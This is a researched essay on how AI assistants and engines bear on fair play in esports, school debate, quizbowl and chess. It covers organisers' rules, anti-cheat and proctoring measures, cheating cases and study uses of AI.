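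In 2026 AVA returned as an animated character in a small desktop display. Tech Edition's *Project Ava aims to blend AI coaching and daily assistance* describes demonstrations in which AVA told players when to call in support, where to aim and when to change position during a fight. On the question of cheating, Razer's *Project AVA* described AVA as a coach and trainer, "not a tool for automated play".

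This reply doesn't answer the objection, which covers advice during play as well as automation. Under Riot's test, the advice Razer demonstrated would be unacceptable in VALORANT even if the player made every movement by hand. If Razer keeps its promise to respect each game's terms, it will have to turn that function off in Riot's games.

Razer (2026) opened a beta programme for AVA in March, but the product was still a prototype in August, according to The Straits Times' *New Razer-NUS AI lab to build companions beyond Tamagotchi, gaming intelligence* (2026). A Razer executive told the newspaper that more than 15,000 people had each put down a $20 deposit. Razer's current page presents AVA as a general companion that plans the day, translates conversations and chats. For games, the page advertises lore, item statistics and encouragement after a loss, but doesn't mention tactics in a fight.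 The FAQ no longer has a question about cheating, though AVA can still analyse what is on the screen. Razer expects early access to begin in early 2027, although an older answer on the same page still gives the second half of 2026.

Microsoft announced its assistant, now called Gaming Copilot, in March 2025. In the Overwatch demonstration, it explained the player's death and recommended a character who would suit the team and the map. Van der Velde's *Microsoft walks back the gaming AI it showed off in Overwatch 2* reports that the website PCGamesN asked how this differed from third-party tools that another shooter, Marvel Rivals, had banned. Fatima Kardar, Microsoft's vice president for gaming AI, replied that the game's creator would decide, and that a feature the creator thought unfair would not be included. She described the Overwatch features as mostly concepts.

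The version that reached Windows that September was more general. According to Xbox's *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits*, a player can press a key during a game, ask a question aloud and get an answer that takes account of what is on the screen. Xbox also offered the assistant on a phone, as a second screen. Most of the announcement's examples come from solo play, such as how to beat a new enemy or who a character is. Neither the announcement nor the product page, Xbox's *Gaming Copilot (Beta)*, mentions competitive matches or describes a way for a publisher to turn the assistant off. Kardar's principle may apply to features that Microsoft builds with a studio, but it is unclear how a studio could apply it to an assistant that is part of Windows.

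Microsoft has since scaled back Gaming Copilot, for a different reason. In March 2026 it was still promising a console version that year (Thubron, 2026, *Microsoft kills Gaming Copilot for Xbox consoles and mobile*). In May the new head of Xbox, Asha Sharma, stopped work on the console version and began winding down the phone version. She explained that console players "aren't excited about that experience" (Parreno, 2026, *It Was An Xbox Decision*). Her announcement did not mention the Windows version, which was still in beta, and Neowin's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is being retired on Xbox* called its future unclear.

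No publisher or major tournament organiser seems to have ruled on either product by name. Riot has little need to, because its existing policies cover software that gives advice during a match, whoever makes it. In games with vaguer rules, players have to guess whether such software is allowed, and relying on a headset manufacturer's assurance in a ranked match is risky.

### What anti-cheat software can and cannot see

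Anti-cheat software runs on the player's computer alongside the game and looks for programs that read or alter the game's memory, fake the player's mouse movements or interfere with the anti-cheat itself. Riot Games' system, Vanguard, runs partly in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, because a cheat running there could otherwise hide from it. The game's servers also record what each player did, which provides further evidence. Riot says it also considers a suspect's style of play, past performance and reports from other players before punishing anyone.

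Penalties range from temporary suspension to permanent exclusion, and Riot may take back rewards a cheater earned in ranked play. It can ban a computer as well as an account. Riot Games' *Competitive Ruling* permanently barred a VALORANT player from teams in all Riot-sanctioned competitions after she evaded a hardware ban, used another player's account and gave false information.

Anti-cheat software works best against programs that tamper with the game. An assistant that only captures the screen and gives spoken advice is harder to classify, since streaming and recording programs capture the screen too. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's new Gaming Copilot AI tool promises to be your personal gaming* raised the question of whether an assistant inside the Windows Game Bar could call out enemy locations, and whether anti-cheat software could detect it. Even then, detecting a standard Windows component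 would reveal little about what the player had asked the assistant.

Anti-cheat software on a gaming computer can't detect advice from a second device, such as a phone on the desk, because the phone runs no code on that computer. The game receives only ordinary inputs from the player. Server data may show that the player made unusually good decisions, but talented players also make them, and other players sometimes do by luck.

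At large in-person events, tournament organisers usually supply the computers, control what is installed on them, keep phones away from the stage and place referees near the players. These measures keep out both unauthorised programs and second devices. FIDE bans phones from the playing hall for the same reason. Enforcement is weaker in online qualifiers, even when organisers ask for cameras and screen recordings, because the players are at home with their own equipment.

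Most people play in ranked matches at home, which have almost none of this protection against outside advice. The maker of an assistant may be better able than the game's publisher to prevent such advice there. Some chess and poker training tools already lock during play, and an assistant that can recognise the game on screen might also recognise that the match is ranked.

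## Debate: AI research before and during a round

In competitive debate, two sides argue for and against a set statement, and a judge decides which side argued better. Debaters do most of their research before a round (a single debate), much as chess players prepare openings. Chess players can't look anything up once a game starts, but many debaters are allowed to search the internet during a round. Using AI during a round can therefore be legal, though the rules are often vague about how much is allowed.

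### What happens in a round

How much debaters can prepare depends on when they learn the topic. American high school policy debaters argue over one government proposal for a whole season. Rostrum (2026), the magazine of the National Speech & Debate Association, lists exploring and developing the Arctic as the policy topic for 2025–26. Lincoln-Douglas debaters, who compete one against one over questions of value, get a new topic every two months, each released about a month ahead according to the calendar in Rostrum (2025). For Public Forum, in which teams of two compete, the association announced the September and October topic on August 1 (Bauschard, 2026, *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI*). The topic is whether the federal government should halt the construction of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that run AI and cloud services.

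Other formats allow much less time. In extemporaneous speaking, a student draws a question about current events and has half an hour to prepare a speech. In British Parliamentary debate, which is common at universities worldwide, teams usually learn the topic fifteen minutes before they speak.

Debaters with weeks to prepare build files of evidence (fully cited quotations from published sources) and write out answers to the arguments they expect. They may read from these files during the round, and the files can be very long. *What High School Debaters Have Really Been Learning About AI* (Downes, 2026) describes a scouting document of more than 2,100 pages that Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, produced from about 10,000 debates on the data-centre topic.

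The round alternates between speeches and cross-examination, in which debaters question each other. Each side also has a few minutes of prep time to use between speeches, which is part of live play. The table gives total minutes under the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) and the standing rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026), a championship for American college teams.

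| Format | Speeches, both sides | Questioning | Prep time for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, high school | 52 | 12 | 8 |
| Lincoln-Douglas | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| Public Forum | 26 | 9 | 3 |
| National Debate Tournament | 60 | 12 | 10 |

Prep time is the main reason "during play" is less clear in debate than in chess. A team that takes three minutes of prep time after an opponent's speech already knows what it has to answer. Debaters who use computers must promptly give their opponents a copy of any evidence they read, so the team may already have much of the opposing case on its laptop. Pasting it into an AI assistant and asking for replies would take seconds. To an observer, this would look similar to searching for a newspaper article, which many tournaments treat as an ordinary part of debating.

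### Preparing with an assistant

Suppose a Public Forum debater is working on the data-centre topic. A coin toss before each round settles who argues which side, so she needs a case for both. When she supports the halt, she wants to argue that data centres raise household electricity bills.

She starts by asking an assistant for sources, and it suggests four. She opens all of them and finds that one, which the assistant called a national study, covers only one state. Assistants with web search are less likely to invent sources than early chatbots were, but they can still misdescribe real ones. She copies the passage she wants from the study itself and records the author, date and page.

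Next she asks for the best case against her argument. One objection is that a data centre helps pay for the grid. If a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour carries $100 of those costs. A data centre that buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours spreads the costs over more sales. If the grid upgrades it needs cost $15 million a year, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $92. It rises above $100 only if the upgrades cost more than $25 million a year. These numbers are made up, but she can see from them that the dispute depends on the cost of the upgrades, and she can now look for evidence on what upgrades really cost and who pays for them.

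She can then use the assistant as a practice opponent. She has it make one argument at a time, answers aloud against a clock, and only afterwards asks what she missed. Answering before asking matters if debate is like chess, where players with a button that showed the best move learned less than players without one. Speaking her answers also prepares her for cross-examination, when she will have no time to consult anything. The practice is still imperfect, because an assistant can answer every point she makes, while a human opponent with four minutes has to choose which ones to leave out.

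Nobody seems to have measured whether this kind of practice helps debaters win. *Artificial Intelligence, Debate, and Education* (Lepp and Majhail, 2026) discusses how AI affects critical thinking, research and writing in high school debate, but it is an essay by debate educators and students, not a controlled trial.

Finally, she records a practice speech and asks the assistant for feedback. The most reliable comments are ones she can check. If the transcript has 760 words and she spoke for four minutes, her pace was 190 words a minute, which many listeners would find fast. The assistant can also list her opponent's five arguments and point out that she answered only four. CEESA's *Speech & Debate Academic Integrity & Use of AI*, a policy for international schools mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, recommends AI for feedback on filler words, clarity and pacing. The assistant's opinion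 on whether she was persuasive is less reliable, because she has to persuade a human judge, and judges differ.

### When it becomes the machine's speech

Up to this point the debater has written her own case. If she asks the assistant for a finished four-minute rebuttal and reads it out, the speech is clearly the assistant's. Most uses fall between the two. She might write the arguments and have the assistant put them in order, or take its point about fixed costs and explain it in her own words.

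CEESA lets students use AI to outline a speech from their own ideas and identify likely counterarguments, but not to write a full speech or design a whole debate strategy. Ohio's state association, OSDA, has treated it as an ethics violation for students to present AI text, copied or paraphrased, as their original work in competition.

A debater who rewords each sentence of an AI-written paragraph is clearly paraphrasing. Hearing an objection from an AI, checking it and building an argument around it is closer to using a coach's suggestion. No rule could draw an exact line between the two. CEESA tells judges to look at whether students can explain and defend their arguments, especially under cross-examination, and provide sources when needed. This is a sensible test of understanding, but it can't reliably show who wrote an argument, since students can learn to defend one written by AI and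 may fumble their own when nervous.

Authorship also matters less in debate than in an original speech, because debaters have long read out material that other people wrote. Teammates share files, and coaches often write arguments. The college championship's rules provide for people who do "argument production" for a team, and require them to judge at least four debates or make an equivalent contribution. The better objection to an AI-written file is that the debater may not understand it, or may have had the AI write it after the round began. It would be odd to object only because she didn't write it herself.

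### The National Speech & Debate Association's rules

The association, the largest body for school debate in the United States, had to deal with the question within months of ChatGPT's release. Its *Competition Rules Board Agenda 3.28.23* (2023) refers to rulings the national office had already made about ChatGPT at qualifying tournaments that season. At the meeting, the board voted 8–0 to prohibit students from quoting or paraphrasing AI text in events that require original speeches (*2023 March Competition Rules Minutes*, 2023).

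According to the board's *CR Board Agenda 9.12.23* (2023), students could still use AI to guide research and generate ideas, even in the half hour before an extemporaneous speech. Debaters could use it for the same purposes before and during the tournament, within the rules on internet devices. The *2023 September Competition Rules Minutes* (2023) record that the board voted 7–0 that month for a revised version, which added an exception for speeches about AI and a ban on performing AI-written material in interpretation events, in which students perform literature.

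The rules for the 2026 National Tournament were much the same. The National Speech & Debate Association prohibited students from quoting or paraphrasing AI text in original speeches, except that a speech about AI could quote it. Debaters could use AI to find articles, ideas and sources, but they could not cite AI as a source. If they quoted or paraphrased evidence, they had to be able to produce the original on request.

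Separate rules cover internet devices in debate rounds. Debaters may go online to retrieve files, exchange evidence, research arguments and talk to their partners. They may not use a device to receive information "for competitive advantage from non-competitors", such as coaches or students who aren't competing. The rules apply to policy, Lincoln-Douglas, Public Forum and two smaller formats. They don't apply to World Schools debate, an international format, so its debaters cannot rely on the permission to go online.

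A debater could therefore ask an assistant for articles or ideas during a round at the 2026 National Tournament. Whether she could have it write her next speech is less clear. The ban on quoting and paraphrasing AI text covers only original speech events, and the debate rules don't mention AI-written replies. But an opponent could cite the list of information that debaters may not receive, which ends with "other information not generated by the participating competitors in your round".

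Taken literally, those words would prohibit AI answers, but they would also prohibit newspaper articles, which the manual's next paragraph lets debaters look up. The list illustrates a ban on help from non-competitors, and the manual's examples of non-competitors are all people, so the ban probably doesn't cover software. The rules are best read as allowing AI as a research aid during a round without settling whether it may write the reply.

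Some debaters have taken the gap in the rules as permission to use AI during a round. The petition *Ban the Use of AI in Speech and Debate Rounds*, launched in October 2025, reports that someone told a novice team its opponents could use AI as much as they liked during a round. A month later, the association's rules committee considered a member's proposal to ban AI in debate and in Congress, a mock legislature. The committee kept the existing rules, according to its *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes* (2025).

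The petition also argues that because national qualifying tournaments must follow the association's rules, AI users will take places from other students. This overlooks an option in the manual that lets a district holding its qualifier in person choose an older set of device rules if it gives sixty days' notice. Those rules require debaters to turn off wireless connections and forbid them to receive information on a device from any source. That would keep online assistants out of the round, although some smaller language models can run offline on a laptop.

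The association does not seem to have announced a different AI rule for 2026–27. Its *Board of Directors Spring Minutes* (2026) report that in May the board heard a presentation from Bauschard and agreed to set up a working group on AI during the new financial year.

### Stricter contests

CEESA's rule is similar to the one in chess. Students may use AI for research before the rounds begin, but they may not use it to generate responses during a live debate. The larger association leaves open whether they may do so.

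The Reagan Foundation's *Competition Expectations* has much the same effect without mentioning AI. It covers a debate series that gives each debater two minutes of prep time. Debaters must bring their speeches and research on paper, may not use laptops or tablets during a round, and may use a phone only as a timer. A judge can enforce these rules by looking at the table, though a phone that is already out is easier to misuse than one in a bag. The rules don't stop a student from bringing an AI-written speech printed beforehand. For online qualifying rounds, the foundation's *2027 Participant Handbook* requires a supervising adult who is judging or immediately available, which is weaker protection than having everyone in one room.

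In its *Rule Changes For the 2025-2026 Season* (2025), the Christian speech and debate league NCFCA banned using devices to prepare, do research or exchange information during the round. The summary lists this ban under speech events and has no matching entry for debate. The next year's summary, *Rule Changes For the 2026-2027 Season* (2026), includes a change for debate, under which information that an AI tool generates no longer counts as available "via public means". This is probably because an opponent cannot look it up, since the same question may get a different answer an hour later.

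The college championship's rules, as revised in March 2026, do not mention AI. During a round, they forbid teams to accept "assistance, suggestions, or coaching from anyone". An AI assistant makes suggestions, but it is doubtful whether it counts as "anyone", since the rule's stated purpose is to prevent "outside persons" from helping. Until the organisers clarify the wording, a team that plans to use AI in its ten minutes of prep time should ask the tournament director first.

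British Parliamentary tournaments mostly avoid the problem. During the fifteen minutes of preparation, teams usually may not go online or talk to a coach, although they can often bring printed notes. Teams also have no prewritten case to read, because nobody knows the topic in advance. AI is still useful for practice because it can supply an unfamiliar topic and then argue the other side.

### How organisers find and punish breaches

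Debate has no equivalent of anti-cheat software, so organisers depend on people to notice and report suspected cheating. At the association's national tournament, an adult representing a school files an online protest that identifies the opponent and round and describes the specific breach. A panel makes the final decision. Debaters who use a device in the round consent to a search of it, but officials may look only at material relevant to the protest. If a debater refuses the search, the officials uphold the protest.

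Debaters who break the device rules face disqualification and lose all their rounds in that event. The paragraph on AI sets no penalty of its own. A chat history could be good evidence if officials saw it, but an opponent would first have to suspect something, and a student typing to an AI assistant looks like one searching her files.

CEESA's procedure is gentler. The judge notes a concern on the judging sheet and takes it to the tournament director, who informs the student's coaches. They talk to the student and report back before the director decides what to do.

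It is much easier to prove that a quotation is fake. At the college championship, a judge who finds that a team has distorted or falsified evidence gives the team a loss and the speaker zero points. If two or more judges agree, the matter goes to a subcommittee that can bar the team from the elimination rounds. A debater who trusts an assistant's invented quotation could face these penalties even where using the assistant was legal.

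There seems to be no public record of a tournament punishing a debater for using AI. The national office's rulings on ChatGPT in 2022–23 come closest, but the agenda that mentions them gives no details. The protests the association's committee discussed in November 2025 were about people, not AI. Several alleged that spectators had messaged debaters by laptop or phone, and the committee recommended limiting spectators' use of technology. The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that AI misuse is rare, because misuse would be hard to spot and many tournaments have no clear rule against it.

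### Open research or unaided thinking

The association has not banned AI because an outright ban would be difficult to enforce and would conflict with the educational goals of speech and debate, according to its *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes* (2024). The committee was considering a proposal to ban AI in extemporaneous speaking but preferred to teach students to use AI responsibly. It gave similar reasons a year later and asked the national office to keep developing resources on the risks of misinformation and bias.

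The argument that an AI ban can't be enforced is strong for preparation, since nobody can supervise students at home, but weaker for the round. The association already forbids coaches to message debaters during a round, even though those messages arrive on the same laptops and are about as hard to detect. If that rule is worth having despite imperfect enforcement, a rule against AI-written replies probably is too.

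The petition's best argument is that students never practise building an argument under pressure if a machine supplies it. It also argues that partners stop working together when an assistant makes the quick decisions for them. Both points concern AI use during the round and are compatible with plenty of AI research beforehand. Other parts of the petition are less convincing. For example, it claims that AI can never be as creative as a person because it draws on existing data, but teenagers also draw on existing data, and the judge hears the argument whether a student or an AI came up with it.

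A rule like CEESA's would address most of these concerns. Students could learn to use AI critically while they prepare and would then have to think for themselves in the round. They would, however, get less practice at judging an AI's answer quickly, which may itself be a useful skill. Tournaments would also have to decide whether to allow ordinary web searches when the search engine shows an AI summary with the results.

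Some educators would say that banning AI only during rounds protects the wrong part of debate. National History Day, an American contest in which students research and present historical topics, used to let them brainstorm and look for sources with AI. It now bans both because its organisers consider these steps part of learning to think historically, according to Education Week's *In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?* (2026). Preparing for a debate could teach students to think in a similar way. A policy debater has eight minutes of prep time in a round but may spend hours every week on research, so if AI weakens students' thinking, most of the damage would probably happen before the round.

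Amy Allen, who trains social studies teachers at Virginia Tech, suggested a compromise to Education Week in which students write their own research questions first and then compare them with the AI's, while a teacher asks what each set is missing. She also warned that students who work on a contest project alone have nobody to guide them through this. A debate coach can provide that guidance, but has to make sure that students write their own questions first.

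## Quiz: study, look-ups and unreleased questions

Quiz contests are stricter than most debate tournaments about help during play, because a player could find the answer to almost any question with a single search. They also have to keep their questions secret until a moderator reads them out, since a player could cheat by studying them days before a match.

### Tossups and daily questions

Quizbowl is a team quiz for schools and universities, with up to four players a side. A match usually has twenty cycles, each starting with a tossup, a question any player may interrupt. The moderator reads clues that run from obscure to easy. The first player to buzz must answer without consulting teammates. A correct answer usually earns 10 points and a bonus, a set of three linked questions the team may discuss.

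*Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) reprints a practice tossup from National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), a company that supplies questions to American tournaments. The answer is the economist Hernando de Soto. The first clue is that one of his books describes how he took nearly a year to license a small garment workshop, and the second is his claim that the assets of the poor are "dead capital". The next clues are two of his titles, *The Other Path* and *The Mystery of Capital*, and the last is that he is a Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. A player who has read *The Other Path* could answer within seconds, but one who knows only the conquistador would need everyone else to wait until the last line.

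In many formats, a team that interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points and cannot try again on that tossup. If p is the chance that a player's answer is right, buzzing earns her team 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The true threshold is somewhat higher because a wrong answer also lets the other team hear the remaining clues, but if she waits, an opponent may buzz first.

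LearnedLeague is an online league whose members answer questions alone at home. Quandt notes in *Not a Trivial Pursuit* that on a hundred mornings a year, each player receives six questions and the name of an opponent, and has about a day to answer. Players also decide how many points each question will be worth to their opponent. They must assign 0 points to one question, 1 point to two, 2 points to two and 3 points to one.

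The league shows players their opponent's record in 18 categories to help them decide how many points to assign each question. In *Inside LearnedLeague, the Enduring Online World of Trivia Fanatics*, Baumann recalls getting four questions right and losing 6–4 to someone who got three. Four points is the minimum for four correct answers, so his opponent had judged his weaknesses perfectly.

### Studying with an assistant

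A player's own results are a good place to start. Baumann answered 78.5 percent of questions on games and sport correctly but only 26.9 percent on art. Then he took up cooking, and food became one of his best subjects. His record didn't show this yet, so opponents kept assigning him high-value food questions, and he came within a game of promotion to the top level.

The best subject to study may be the one that accounts for the most missed questions, even if the player's percentage is lower in another. Suppose art makes up 8 percent of questions and a player gets 30 percent of them right, while classical music makes up 3 percent and she gets 10 percent right. In every hundred questions she misses 5.6 on art and 2.7 on music, so art comes first. A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but an assistant is more useful for the next step, which is to read the art questions she missed and look for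 a pattern, such as that most were about Dutch painters.

She can then make flashcards from old question sets, thousands of which are free online. Bentley's *AI Question Writing Guide* suggests having a coding agent find every visual arts tossup in a set and make cards from the clues missing from a player's deck. The Partnership for Academic Competition Excellence (PACE), which runs a national high school championship, published the guide in February 2026. From the de Soto tossup, the agent might make a card asking which economist wrote about "dead capital". One clue per card is probably best, because a card with the whole tossup would mostly teach her to recognise that tossup.

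Once she runs out of old questions on a topic, she can ask an AI assistant for new ones. Bentley found that AI-written tossups looked convincing but often put clues in the wrong order or gave too much away. ChatGPT opened two tossups on Eleanor of Aquitaine with so much context that, in his view, many players would have buzzed at once. Suppose the assistant writes a tossup on de Soto with the four clues below.

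| Clue in the draft | What she finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| This Peruvian founded the Institute for Liberty and Democracy | True, but his nationality narrows the field too soon | Save "Peruvian" for the last line |
| He argued that weak property rights keep countries poor | True of other economists too, such as Douglass North | Use the phrase "dead capital" |
| He wrote *The Other Path* with the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa | False, since Vargas Llosa only wrote the foreword | Mention the foreword |
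| For 10 points, name this author of *The Mystery of Capital* | True and easy, so it belongs at the end | None |

A false clue is the most serious error in a practice question, because she might memorise it. She can ask the assistant for a source for each clue and open it, but it is safer to supply an article or chapter and have the assistant take clues only from that. Bentley did this with a magazine article about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and trusted the resulting clues more than those another assistant wrote without a source.

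An assistant can also check questions that people wrote. Claude found an error in a question from PACE's 2025 championship, and Bentley accepted that it was real. He expects such checks to become a regular part of editing, but he still found plenty of false alarms.

Many quizbowl players write questions as a way to study, and a player who leaves all the writing to an assistant misses that study. A writer has to decide which facts about de Soto matter and which are harder than others, and she tends to remember what she looked up. Chess players learned less when they could get help on demand, and the same may well be true of quiz players, although no comparable trial seems to exist. She could write the tossup herself and have the assistant look for mistakes.

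### Looking up answers during play

According to NAQT's *Online Tournament Guide*, the most common way to cheat at online quizbowl is to look up answers on the internet. The guide tells staff to watch for changes in the light reflected from a monitor, the sound of typing, arm movements that suggest typing, and players whose attention leaves the screen.

With an AI assistant, a player may not need to type. In LearnedLeague, she could photograph the six questions. In an online quizbowl match, a phone next to her laptop could listen to the moderator and show a new guess after each clue. She would still have to look at the phone or hear it, which a camera might catch, but two of NAQT's four signs would be absent.

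The Academic Competition Federation, which runs college tournaments, already forbids players to use personal electronic devices at any point in a match, including the breaks, and bans prepared notes (ACF, 2024). Its appendix on online play lets players use the one device they need to compete, but only for the functions that competing requires. Players have eight seconds to answer once the moderator recognises their buzz. An assistant that has been listening since the first clue could easily supply an answer in that time, though a player would struggle to type a search.

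NAQT wants every player and spectator on camera, with the whole face visible. It also recommends extra staff to watch the video, because a moderator can't easily read questions and study faces at the same time. But it forbids everyone, including the tournament director, from recording a match. NAQT accepts that recordings could help with cheating allegations, but it decided that the risk of leaked questions and the difficulty of getting permission to film minors outweighed that benefit.

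PACE's *National Scholastic Championship Official Gameplay Rules* (2026), by contrast, allow recordings if both teams, the moderator and the tournament director agree. Officials may then use them to investigate severe misconduct. An AI assistant that saves the audio while it listens would break all three organisations' rules on recording as well as those on outside assistance.

LearnedLeague has much less protection in its daily matches, where nobody watches the players and the league relies on their honour. New members have traditionally needed an existing member to vouch for them, everyone plays under their real name, and the results emails end with "Don't forfeit! Don't cheat!" Shayne Bushfield, who runs the league, told Baumann that he occasionally catches cheats and bans them for life, but he would not explain how he catches them. There is also little temptation to cheat, since the only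 prize is a scarf for the overall champion.

The league does supervise the championship that decides who gets the scarf. A player's account of the 2019 event, *Area Man Loses Contest* (2019), describes 164 qualifiers answering four rounds of twelve questions back to back while proctors watched by video chat. A low score under supervision could be a sign that a player had looked up answers all season, but it could also be the result of a bad day.

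Nobody knows how common look-ups are, and NAQT declines to estimate. *Cheating*, a page on the player-maintained QBWiki, says that online accusations rarely come with firm proof. In one confirmed case, an experienced player admitted in 2020 to cheating on about ten tossups at an online tournament, and ACF banned him for a year.

### Questions obtained before play

QBWiki calls early access to questions the most common form of cheating at in-person tournaments. In the best-known case, a flaw in NAQT's writing software, discovered in 2013, had let people who wrote for the company see some or all of the questions in sets they were eligible to play. NAQT vacated the college championship titles Harvard had won in 2010 and 2011.

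Other players got the questions without exploiting a software flaw. One emailed organisers posing as someone with a legitimate reason to see the questions, and the organisers sent them. Others befriended players around the country and asked them for copies.

In another case, a tournament used a set that was already in a public archive, and a player downloaded it beforehand. Honest players also study by downloading old sets, so this was cheating only because he was about to compete on that set.

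Organisers often use the same set of questions at several tournaments over several months, and players call a set "clear" once people may discuss it freely. Until then, under both ACF's and PACE's rules, someone who has not played the set may not discuss its questions with someone who has. The rules also treat any attempt by a competitor to see the questions early as cheating. A team that realises it has accidentally played the set before must say so and forfeit its remaining matches.

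Chess rules do not limit what a player may know when she sits down, whereas quizbowl players must not have seen the questions. A player who has seen them still answers from memory, without a device, but the match is no longer a useful test. Its few hundred questions are a sample of the many thousands the writers could have asked. If she knows which ones are coming, her score is weak evidence of how she would have done on the rest, even if she went to a library and learned each answer properly.

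### Giving an assistant a confidential set

A player who obtained the questions for next month's championship could ask an assistant to turn them into flashcards. Bentley describes PACE's national set as 24 packets, each with 21 tossups and 21 bonuses. Each bonus has three parts, so the set has 504 tossup answers and 1,512 bonus answers. Making 2,016 cards by hand would take days, but an assistant could do most of the work in minutes.

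She cheated when she obtained the file, but studying the cards would be much of how she turned it into points. No match is in progress, so a tool that locks only during live play would still help her. Her request could be identical to an honest one about an old set, and the important difference is whether the questions are still in use. A date or a warning at the top of the file may show that, but a pasted list of questions may not.

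Some people have good reasons to show an assistant unreleased questions. Bentley recommends that editors use AI to proofread packets, add pronunciation guides and search for topics that come up too often. An editor who isn't competing gains no advantage from this, but someone else may be able to open the conversation or shared notebook. QBWiki warns organisers not to keep questions in a shared team email account for the same reason, and a shared AI account is no safer. The assistant's provider may also keep the text or train on it, depending on the settings.

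NAQT's *Honor Code* prohibits deliberately helping others get questions improperly. It also prohibits "creating the temptation for others to cheat", with no mention of intent. An editor who carelessly left a set in a shared notebook could arguably break the second rule but not the first.

Early access is harder to detect than a look-up because the player does nothing odd during the match. But she might buzz unusually early and almost never be wrong, score far more than she did last month, or do much better on tossups than on bonuses. QBWiki treats such patterns as suspicious but rarely conclusive, since an honest player may have studied the right topics.

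Organisers therefore rely heavily on people reporting cheating. NAQT requires anyone who knows of possible misconduct to report it, and it may punish a whole team or contact the school. ACF and PACE let a tournament director eject a cheat after one offence and turn the results into forfeits, even after the tournament is over.

### How well AI answers quiz questions

Looking up an answer helps only if the answer is right. In 2019, four former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* beat a University of Maryland system at quizbowl by 190 to 160. Computers have since become more accurate than strong players. Carroll reports that AI answered about 70 percent of a recent set of quizbowl questions correctly, while humans answered about 55 percent correctly.

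The same project ran two tournaments in June 2025, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, and these provide a more detailed comparison. QANTA refers to both the Maryland system and the competition that grew out of it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems at these tournaments. Writers made the questions hard for both people and computers.

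On each part of a bonus, the human team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. The team's first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7 percent for the final answers. The human figure may be a little low because the first answer earned no points and teams knew they would see the AI answers before making a final choice.

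People were better than the AI systems at knowing when to buzz. They were wrong on 20.0 percent of their buzzes, compared with 29.4 percent for the systems. One system was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. When teams used the systems' stated confidence to choose between answers, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. A cheat with a phone would have the same trouble deciding which answers to trust.

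Those systems ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer result, from the 2026 competition, also used an older model because the contest rewards efficiency. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, report the highest overall score on the leaderboard. Their tossup system was a small model that cost 14 cents to run on the whole official test. It buzzed on 94.2 percent of the questions and was right on 72.5 percent of those buzzes.

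Das and Provath had told the system to buzz only when it was at least 90 percent sure, so it was still much too confident. There seem to be no published quizbowl scores for the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better than any of these figures suggest.

### Computers as teammates

An ACF tournament could eject a player for looking at a computer's answer, but doing so was part of the game at QANTA 2026. QANTA's competition, scheduled for one day in June at the University of Maryland and one online, added photographs, maps and diagrams to the clues.

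Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, a team has up to three people and must include at least one computer player. Before each round, the teams draft computers, and the team with the worst record picks first. A computer normally buzzes for itself on tossups. Its human teammates can instead decide when it buzzes, or mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams in 2025, compared with leaving their computers on throughout.

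Under the bonus rules, a team gets 10 points for a correct answer if it commits before seeing what the computers suggest, and 5 if it looks first. (It can also earn 1 point by looking and then correctly judging that nobody has the answer.) Let p be the team's chance of being right alone and q its chance after looking. Ignoring the extra point, looking gives a higher expected score when 5q is greater than 10p, or p is less than half of q.

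At the average accuracy of the 2025 teams, committing would earn 10 × 0.428 = 4.28 points for each part and looking would earn 5 × 0.817 = 4.09. Because these are so close, a team would gain little from always committing or always looking, and has to judge each question separately. If it expects to be right 80 percent of the time with the computers' help, it should look whenever it is less than 40 percent sure of its own answer.

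## How engine cheating in chess is detected and punished

A chess game leaves more to examine than a correct quiz answer, which looks the same whether the player knew it or looked it up. The game is a record of dozens of moves that anyone can compare with an engine's. Chess officials have made that comparison for about twenty years. It has helped them catch cheats but has also made honest players look guilty.

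### Cases that changed practice

In 2006 Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik played a match in Elista, Russia, to unite two rival world titles. Topalov's manager complained that Kramnik kept visiting his private toilet, which had no cameras. The appeals committee closed the private toilets. Kramnik forfeited the fifth game by refusing to play, but won the match in a tiebreak. During the match, the manager also published figures showing how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz. Nobody produced evidence of cheating, and the figures meant little because nobody knew how often an honest player of Kramnik's strength would match an engine in those positions. Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist and chess master, began working on that question after the dispute.

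At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a team event, the French player Sébastien Feller cheated with help from his team's coach and a man in France. The man followed Feller's games with an engine and texted moves to the coach, who passed them on to Feller in the playing hall, so searching Feller would have revealed nothing. The French federation discovered the scheme through the text messages, and FIDE later suspended all three men. A joint committee of FIDE and the players' association later proposed three levels of protection for tournaments, along with on-site inspections and an online tool for screening games (FIDE, 2014).

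Igors Rausis, a Latvian grandmaster, came close to the world's top fifty in his late fifties, an age at which most grandmasters are getting weaker. Officials were already watching him, partly because of Regan's statistics, but the proof came from a photograph of him using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in July 2019. He admitted it, and FIDE took away his title and banned him for six years. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites the case as a sign of how serious the problem had become.

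The pandemic moved most competitive chess online in 2020, and prize money followed, with players competing from home and no arbiter in the room. That autumn, Chess.com disqualified the winning team in its professional league after concluding that one of its players had broken the site's rules, which he denied. FIDE's regulations (2022) included a separate statistical threshold for online games.

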